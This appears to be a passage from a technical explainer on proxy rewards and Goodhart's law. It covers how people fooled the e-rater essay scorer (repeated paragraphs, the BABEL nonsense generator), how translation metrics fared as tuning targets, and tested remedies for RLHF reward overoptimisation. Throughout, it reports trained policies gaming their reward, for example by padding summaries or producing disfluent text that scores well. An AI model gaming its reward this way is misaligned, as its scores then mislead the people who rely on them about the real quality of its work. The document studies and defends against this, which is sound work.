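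The same researchers had recently compared e-rater with human graders on ordinary essays, so the two sets of results can go side by side:

| Scores within one point of each other | Ordinary essays | Essays meant to fool e-rater |
|---|---|---|
| Two human graders | 99% | 92% |
| e-rater and a human grader | 93% | 65% |

On the trick essays, the human graders still correlated with each other at 0.82, but e-rater correlated with them at only 0.42 and 0.37. Range restriction can't fully explain the drop, because it lowers a correlation without making the errors larger, and here the errors grew. Part of the drop comes from the study's design, because the writers were asked for essays on which e-rater and human graders would disagree.

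Writers found it easier to raise e-rater's score than to lower it. Of the 30 essays they expected to score too high, 26 did, eight of them by two points or more on the six-point scale. Only 10 of the 24 they expected to score too low did. Some of this difference may be because e-rater tends to overrate odd essays whatever the writer intended. The most successful trick was to repeat the same paragraphs several times. Other writers rambled or argued badly while using relevant words and complex sentences.

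This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, because the optimiser is a person who knows about the score and has a goal of their own. A training algorithm finds high-scoring outputs by trial and error, but a person can read the list of features and work out what to write. Both can exploit a lack of earlier examples, as a summariser does when it pads its output and a student does when they repeat a paragraph. Few students had ever handed in the same paragraph five times, so e-rater's designers had no reason to penalise it.

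Powers and colleagues concluded that e-rater might grade inaccurately if used alone on an important test. ETS added filters for repetitive or off-topic essays.

### Nonsense from a generator

In 2014 Les Perelman of MIT and three undergraduates got past the filters with a program called BABEL, which turns up to three keywords into an essay of grammatical nonsense. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, says that they met weekly for four weeks to develop it and relied largely on ETS's published account of e-rater's features. One essay that received the top score includes the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

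Perelman submitted 38 BABEL essays to ETS's paid practice site for the GRE, where e-rater is the only grader. None scored below 4 out of 6, and 16 scored 6. Fourteen of the essays that scored 6 were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the 1,000-word limit, because Perelman had interleaved the paragraphs of two essays to double the length. This suggests that length greatly affected the scores, though Perelman doesn't give the lengths of the essays that scored lower.

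ETS researchers then repeated the test on a much larger scale. For *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018), Cahill, Chodorow and Flor generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays for five writing tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5, and none triggered a filter. The 2016 version, which had new features for coherence and grammar, lowered many scores to 3 on some tasks but left scores on others almost unchanged.

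The researchers also compared the feature values of BABEL's essays with those of real essays that had similar e-rater scores. The two groups did not overlap at all on vocabulary and barely overlapped on word length, because BABEL used rarer and longer words than students do. A linear score cannot flag such values as abnormal. It gives credit in proportion to word rarity, even beyond the range found in human-graded essays.

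The features contained enough information to detect the nonsense essays. Cahill and colleagues trained a classifier made of many decision trees on the same features, and it separated BABEL essays from real ones with no errors in 41,260 test cases. It flagged fewer than a hundred of 434,656 essays from real tests, and human graders had given nearly all of those the lowest score or no score. The weighted sum had failed because it was extrapolating, which a second model could detect by checking only whether an essay resembled real ones. A patent by Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2023), also called *Developing An E-rater Advisory To Detect Babel-generated Essays*, covers the method.

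Perelman responds that the detector solves a problem nobody has, since no student can run BABEL in an exam room. Students can, however, memorise long words and pad their sentences, and Perelman doubts that the detector would notice. An earlier ETS experiment is partly reassuring. It replaced up to 5% of the words in real GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80% to 90% of the scores didn't change. But 5% is at most ten words in a 200-word essay. A well-coached student's essay probably falls between these lightly altered essays and BABEL's output, a range that neither experiment covers. Cahill and colleagues agree that essays with a little nonsense among sensible sentences are harder to detect.

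They also tried a more general check, the average similarity in meaning between all pairs of content words in an essay. On four of the five tasks, this measure separated most BABEL essays from real ones. On the fifth, where students summarise and compare two sources, the groups overlapped considerably.

### Real test takers and the human grader

Some real students may have exploited the score. According to Wendler and Bridgeman, average scores from e-rater and from human graders were almost identical for most groups of GRE test takers. The notable exception was mainland China, where e-rater's scores were more than half a standard deviation higher. ETS researchers quoted by Perelman suggest that Chinese coaching schools may be responsible, because they have students memorise long passages. A human grader may recognise such a passage as somewhat off topic, while e-rater gives credit for its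 grammar and structure. TOEFL Resources, a test-preparation blog, describes a similar technique, in which students memorise an opening sentence about health with a blank for the question's topic.

Laboratory studies don't provide this kind of evidence, because the optimisers here are people whose university admission may depend on the result, and their teachers have years to learn what scores well. But nobody assigned students to coaching at random, so something else may explain the gap. The gap didn't appear for Taiwan, which counts against an explanation based on language alone. But a later ETS analysis found that e-rater penalises grammatical errors too lightly, overvalues long essays and sometimes undervalues content. Any of these could favour one group without anybody trying to game the test. Perelman also cites ETS data in which e-rater gave African American test takers lower scores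 than human graders did, which gaming can't explain.

ETS's main safeguard on the GRE was to keep e-rater's score out of the grade. Under the *check score* rule that Wendler and Bridgeman describe, one human grades the essay and ETS compares that grade with e-rater's score. If the two disagree, a second human reads the essay, and the student gets the average of the human grades. ETS chose this rule over averaging human and machine scores partly because of the results for mainland China. The rule removes most of the benefit of inflating e-rater's score, since a padded essay with a high machine score and a low human grade goes to another human reader. But if the first grader is also too generous, the two scores agree and no second human reads the essay.

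The rule also limits the savings, because a person must still score every essay. Human scoring is affordable for exam essays but not for the million summaries that may need scores in a single training run.

Language models have since changed what a screening system has to detect. *Detection of AI-generated Essays in Writing Assessments* (2023) notes that five years earlier, even untrained readers could easily recognise machine-written essays. An essay from a modern model makes sense, so a test for incoherence won't flag it, and a human grader may well give it a high mark too. The score may then describe the essay accurately, and the problem is that the student didn't write it.

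### Translation metrics as targets

Translation researchers could study the problem under more controlled conditions. Around 2010, a typical translation system rated each candidate translation by a weighted sum of internal scores. Engineers *tuned* the system by searching for the weights that scored best on an automatic metric, which compared the output with human reference translations. This search optimised the system for the metric, which served as the proxy reward.

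The usual metric was BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with the reference. Its rival METEOR also accepts word variants and synonyms, and has parameters that its developers fitted to human judgements. Let $P$ be the share of the translation's words that match the reference and $R$ the share of the reference's words that the translation matches. In its basic form the score is

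$$\frac{PR}{\alpha P + (1-\alpha)R}\left(1 - \gamma\left(\frac{c}{m}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

where $m$ is the number of matched words and $c$ is the number of unbroken runs they form. The second factor penalises translations whose matching words are scattered or out of order. The developers chose $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to maximise the correlation with human ratings, with separate values for different languages and types of judgement. Lavie and Agarwal (2007), in *Meteor*, report that METEOR correlated with human judgements significantly better than BLEU did.

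METEOR's better correlation with human ratings didn't make it a better tuning target than BLEU. When METEOR's developers tuned an Urdu–English system in 2011, the versions of the metric fitted to human judgements did worse than BLEU. A version they had rebalanced specifically for tuning consistently did better than BLEU.

The formula suggests one possible reason. If a translation is exactly as long as the reference, $P$ and $R$ are equal and $\alpha$ has no effect on the score. Ratings of translations of about the right length therefore provide little evidence about $\alpha$, even though $\alpha$ determines how much a system gains from writing more. Suppose the reference has 20 words, and one translation has 20 words, of which 14 match, while another has 28, of which 16 match. Without the penalty for word order, the first scores 0.70 whatever the value of $\alpha$. The longer one scores 0.67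 with $\alpha = 0.5$ but 0.77 with $\alpha = 0.9$, so a system tuned with the higher value would learn to add words. Similarly, the rated outputs hardly constrained the summariser's weight on length.

WMT, an annual workshop that compares translation systems, tested metrics as targets more directly. In its *Invitation-only Task* on tunable metrics (2011), participants used their own metrics to tune the parameters of the same translation system. The organisers then had people judge the results to see whether the choice of metric made a perceptible difference. The developers of the metric TESLA had reported that people preferred translations from a system tuned with it to those from one tuned with BLEU, but that advantage did not appear in the WMT task. A year later BLEU was still the standard choice for tuning, partly because it was fast to compute and partly because there was no evidence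 that any other metric produced better systems.

The WMT task avoids the main weakness of the essay data, since only the metric varied and people judged the outcome. But there was no clear winner, perhaps because the metrics' higher correlations did not help in optimisation, or perhaps because the system had too little room to improve for a better metric to matter. Tuning could only change how the system weighted its existing components, which is much lighter optimisation than retraining a model.

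Reinforcement learning optimised metrics more strongly. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes how researchers began to train text generators directly on metrics such as BLEU, and the models learned to produce text that scored well but wasn't fluent. To counter this, some researchers added further rewards by hand or mixed in ordinary training on human text. Metrics that compare meaning instead of wording later reduced the problem significantly.

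Modern metrics still make many mistakes when two translations are close in quality. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a translation metric from 2022, on difficult pairs in which human raters had scored one translation somewhat higher than the other. It picked the higher-rated translation between 59% and 86% of the time, depending on the languages, compared with 50% for guessing. Much larger language models did better on translations into English, but not into Chinese. These comparisons matter more as systems improve and their outputs become harder to tell apart.

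Gehrmann expects both metrics and reward models to follow human preferences for typical outputs and diverge from them for rare ones, and therefore recommends that the two fields share methods but not replace metrics with reward models or the reverse. If a team trains a translation system on a metric and then reports its score on the same metric, the score can rise even if the translations have not improved.

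## Keeping the weights valid during training: what has been tested

Before changing anything, a designer should check whether the weighted reward still predicts human ratings of the trained policy's outputs. To do this, the designer can have people rate a fresh sample of those outputs and regress the ratings on the proxy reward.

### The slope test

The slope of the regression line is the number to look at, provided reward and ratings both stay in their original units, with the means and standard deviations from the rated set. If the designer computes new z-scores on the new sample, the slope becomes the correlation, and range restriction lowers it.

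Suppose that reinforcement learning has raised the summariser's average reward by 1.5 standard deviations and halved its spread. On the original 500 summaries the slope was 0.545. If the same line still holds, the average quality of the new summaries should be 0.545 × 1.5 = 0.82, and the range-restriction formula predicts a correlation of 0.31. Here are three results the designer might get:

| | Slope | Correlation | Average quality |
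|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.545 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Result A | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Result B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Result C | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

In result A, the correlation has nearly halved but the line hasn't moved, so the regressional effect is enough to explain the drop. In result B, the slope is almost flat, which indicates the extremal effect. A negative slope would mean that the higher-scoring summaries are now worse.

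In result C, the slope is fine but average quality is too low. This happens if the policy adds 60 words of useless padding to every summary, which raises every reward but improves no summary. The reward still ranks the new summaries correctly against one another, so the problem doesn't show up in the slope. It does show up in the earlier check, which compares average quality with the line's forecast. Both checks can use the same ratings.

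If training has halved the spread, about 80 ratings give an 80% chance of telling a flat slope from the original one. Detecting a slope that has fallen by half takes about 350. If training has cut the spread to a quarter, detecting even a flat slope takes about 310. Selecting summaries by their reward doesn't change the slope of a straight line, so people can rate only summaries from the top and bottom tenths of the new rewards. About 25 ratings are then enough instead of 80, but they wouldn't reveal a bend in the middle.

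Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) supply the theory behind the test in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*. They show that under ideal training with a KL penalty, each further nat of KL divergence raises average quality by the current slope times the penalty coefficient. Each further point of average reward therefore raises average quality by the slope, so optimisation stops helping when the slope reaches zero. Real training departs from this ideal, for example when the model learns to pad every summary. When they trained a small language model, its quality, as measured by a second reward model, rose about half as much as it would have under ideal training at the same KL divergence.

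They also try to forecast the gain before any training, with the formula

$$\Delta Q \approx A\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}} + B\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

Both constants come from ratings of existing outputs. $A$ depends on the correlation and $B$ on how the relation curves. In the earlier example, where quality is $z - 0.1z^2$, $A$ is 1.41 and $B$ is −0.2, and these values reproduce the example's curve exactly. On the *SummEval* ratings, with one rater's scores as the proxy and the other raters' as true quality, forecasts at 0.1 nats were off by 0.017 on average, while the average gain was 0.215. Without $B$, they were off by 0.031. However, the main tests went no further than 0.1 nats, and even best-of-2 moves the policy by 0.19 nats. For stronger optimisation, a designer still has to rate new outputs.

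*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a related check, made every 50 training steps, of how often the proxy and a gold model ranked pairs of the current policy's outputs the same way. Range restriction lowers this agreement too.

### What the remedies were tested on

Researchers have tried several ways to limit the harm when the correlation weakens, besides the divergence penalties and worst-case training described earlier. No experiment below both fitted feature weights to human ratings and had people compare policies trained with and without the remedy.

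| Remedy | Reward in the main tests | Measure of true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting on new ratings | Neural reward model | Larger reward model |
| Capping or saturating | Weighted sum of two text metrics; neural reward model | Other automatic metrics; language-model judges |
| Early stopping | Neural reward model | Larger reward model |
| Dropping criteria at random | Weighted yes-or-no criteria, not fitted to ratings | Stronger language-model judge |
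| Repairing a hand-written reward | Hand-written rewards for control tasks | Known true reward |

### Refitting on new ratings

The most direct remedy is to have people rate the trained policy's outputs, refit the weights and continue training. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their curve for reinforcement learning, $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, the gains add up to

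$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta d\log k.$$

The last term is the benefit of refitting. At the distance where the gain from a single round peaks, two rounds give 1.7 times that gain and four rounds give 2.4 times. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short.

This benefit depends on $\beta$, the mostly extremal part of the curve, not on $\alpha$, the regressional part. New ratings can show that 200-word summaries are worse than the old line predicted, and they also make the weights more precise. But coverage, length and freedom from repetition don't measure accuracy, however many summaries people rate.

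Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small neural reward models, using a larger reward model in place of human raters. In the first round, the larger model's score (the gold score) became negative at distances beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive there when each round restarted from the base policy. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Fitting the reward to preferences from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones.

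Continuing from the previous round's policy worked badly. After that policy had overoptimised a second time, its average gold score never rose above zero again. Gao and colleagues' formula assumes that each round continues from the last, but that rounds are short enough to limit overoptimisation. Wolf and colleagues' rounds were long, so their result doesn't contradict the formula. A designer who refits late should probably also restart training from the base policy.

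Pooling all the ratings may work less well for a weighted sum, because a straight line can't fit a relationship that rises and then falls. In the example where quality peaks at 180 words, if the first policy averaged 240 words, a line fitted only to the new ratings would have a slope of −0.6, so the next policy would write ever shorter summaries. A line fitted to equal numbers of old and new ratings would have a slope of +0.2, so it would still reward length even though the summaries were already 60 words too long.

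The designer can fix this by adding a squared term. The original 500 ratings gave little information about where the peak was, but with 250 ratings at each of the two lengths and the same amount of noise, a fitted curve would locate it to within about five words. Refitting should therefore check the shape of the relation as well as update the weights.

### Capping features

A cap stops a feature from adding to the reward beyond a chosen value. If the designer caps the z-score of length at 2.3, the 99th percentile of the rated set, words beyond about 126 add nothing to the reward. In the bending example, a policy that averaged this length would reach a quality of 1.7, compared with 2.4 at the peak. The cap gives up some real improvement to keep length within the range where the ratings support a linear relationship.

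*KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes a stricter design. Format, length and diversity each pass or fail, and the reward is the lowest of the three results. Extreme values earn no extra reward, and doing well on one feature can't make up for failing another.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) ran the test closest to a feature-weighted reward in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. The reward combined METEOR with a score for whether the reply had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question. They used an average of other automatic metrics as a stand-in for true quality. When they optimised either score alone, this average rose and then fell. They call the turning point the *proxy point*.

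They then let the weights change during training. In one version, a score's weight dropped once the policy's average reached the proxy point. In another, the weight could become negative, which pushed the score back down if it rose too far. Both beat training with fixed weights, even though the researchers had taken the fixed weights from the best of ten runs. In the first version, however, the intent score kept rising past its proxy point, which may explain why that version finished slightly behind the other. Removing the reward for a feature doesn't stop it from rising if it correlates with something the policy is still rewarded for.

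The thresholds also had to be accurate. Setting them 10% too low made quality level off early, and setting them 10% too high led to overoptimisation again. Proxy points found for the two scores together worked better than points found separately, because the scores were correlated. Similarly, the best cap on length for the summariser would depend on coverage. Finding the points took ten training runs with repeated measurements of quality. Searching within a single run took less computation and did well, though the search space was small with only two scores. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the method to one learned reward model and finds its threshold in the same way, by training without a KL penalty and tracking a gold model's score.

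A cap limits how much a policy can gain from a bad feature but doesn't remove the incentive. A policy rewarded for including figures will still add them until it reaches the cap, even if they don't improve the summary. Every summary then gets the same score on that feature, which no longer helps to distinguish good summaries from bad ones. Shi and Knox suggest using measures diverse enough that raising all of them at once requires roughly the behaviour the designer wants. If that worked, a policy that reached every cap would be writing good summaries, but they don't test the idea.

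### Saturating the total reward

A designer can also limit the total. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, subtracted the reward of a reference answer and passed the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that levels off at 1. They compared this with other transformations of the same neural reward. A language model judged the answers against the starting model's after one pass through the data, with an adjustment for length:

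| Transformation of the reward | Win rate | Answer length relative to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 2.2 |
| Standardised with the running mean and standard deviation | 0.0% | 3.5 |
| Clipped at one running standard deviation from the running mean | 0.0% | 3.4 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1.3 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 1.3 |

Clipping failed completely, probably because the cap rose with the running mean as the policy earned higher rewards. A fixed cap did reduce reward hacking. The running minimum and maximum also move, so this explanation may be incomplete, but the result is a good reason to keep the means and standard deviations from the rated set fixed during training.

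Fu and colleagues report that the sigmoid hardly raised peak quality during training. Its main benefit was keeping quality near that peak for longer. Two of the researchers also compared 200 answers from sigmoid-trained policies with reference answers, and preferred the policy's in 70% and 71.5% of cases. They didn't rate answers from policies trained without the sigmoid, so this comparison gives little evidence about whether the sigmoid helped.

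### Stopping early

Early stopping leaves the reward unchanged. People rate samples from several points in training, and the designer keeps the version with the best ratings. This limits the loss directly but requires many ratings. Detecting a fall of 0.2 standard deviations between two versions takes about 300 ratings of each, so checking ten versions would take about 3,000, six times as many as the designer used to fit the weights. The designer also needs fresh ratings of the chosen version, because the ratings that led to its selection tend to overstate its quality (the winner's curse).

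Moskovitz and colleagues point out that early stopping works poorly for combined rewards, because the parts go wrong at different times. Padding may start to hurt while coverage is still improving, so stopping then gives up the remaining gain in coverage. The best fixed weights also depend on how long training lasts. When they trained for three times as long as the weights had been tuned for, adjustable weights held up better than fixed ones.

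Two findings suggest ways to decide when to stop training with fewer human ratings. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at nearly the same KL divergence. If that holds more widely, a designer could find the stopping point with a small model and use it for a large one. In Fu and colleagues' runs with the sigmoid, the win rate was high around the time the training reward levelled off, so a designer could stop when the reward curve flattens. This wouldn't work with an uncapped weighted sum, which can keep rising.

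### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, used rubrics whose weights had not been fitted to ratings. At each training step, they removed a random share of a prompt's criteria and scored all the answers to that prompt on the rest. A trick that satisfies only one criterion therefore gets no reward on the many steps where that criterion is removed. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

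On average, dropping criteria at random only scales down an answer's lead over the others, and GRPO's standardisation removes the scaling. Dropping criteria also adds noise, which is greatest for answers that depend on a single criterion. Suppose two answers are each 0.6 ahead of the average, one through a single criterion and the other by 0.1 on each of six. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 0.3, but the standard deviation is 0.30 for the first answer and 0.12 for the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of narrow tricks, but they present this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

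They trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions, and tested them on separate benchmarks. A cheap model judged the answers in training, and a stronger one provided the gold score. These are the results for the largest model:

| | Medical: peak | Medical: late in training | Science: peak | Science: late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
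| About 30% dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In the science runs, the gold score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600 with half of the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Dropout would have helped little if training had stopped at the peak. In the medical runs, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters. Each setting had only one run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

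Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because when one is dropped the policy can keep earning credit from the other. Dropping similar criteria together gave better gold scores for every model size in both subjects. Coverage and length overlap in the same way. Yang and colleagues also tested a method that gives more weight to criteria on which a prompt's answers differ most. It scored 27.0 on the medical benchmark, below ordinary training, possibly because it gave the most weight to the criteria that the policy was learning to exploit.

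Dropout can't correct bad weights, because every criterion keeps its share of the reward on average. It also requires a fairly long list of criteria. Yang and colleagues always keep at least three, so none of the summariser's three features could be dropped.

### Repairing a hand-written reward

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's reward $R$ and add a learned correction $g$. In each round they train a policy on $R + g$, gather preferences between its behaviour and a reference policy's, and refit $g$ to all the preferences collected so far. The comparisons therefore concentrate on whatever the current policy has learned to exploit.

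A preference shows that one score is too high relative to another, but not which of them to change. In the summariser example, a padded 230-word summary with average coverage scores 1.05 and an ordinary summary scores zero. If a rater prefers the ordinary one, the correction could lower the first score or raise the second. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume that hand-written rewards mostly go wrong by overrating bad behaviour, so they minimise

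$$L_{\text{pref}}(R+g) + \lambda_1 \underset{\text{pairs } R \text{ ranks correctly}}{\mathrm{mean}}\big[g(a)^2 + g(b)^2\big] + \lambda_2 \underset{\text{pairs } R \text{ ranks wrongly}}{\mathrm{mean}}\big[g(\text{preferred})^2\big].$$

The first term fits the preferences. The second discourages changes where the original reward was already right, and the third favours lowering the overrated behaviour's score. The method reduces $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ over the rounds, so that enough evidence can override the assumption.

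On control tasks known for reward hacking, the method matched or beat every alternative tested and needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. When the true reward is linear in known features, one variant's losses during learning are provably within a constant factor of the bound guaranteed for an earlier method.

These experiments used preferences simulated from the true reward, and none of the tasks involved writing text. Each round requires another training run. Because the correction is a neural network, the designer can no longer read the whole reward as a list of weights. A policy may also learn to exploit errors in the correction. A designer could instead limit the correction to a few named features, such as a penalty on words beyond 140, but it would catch only the exploits that those features measure.
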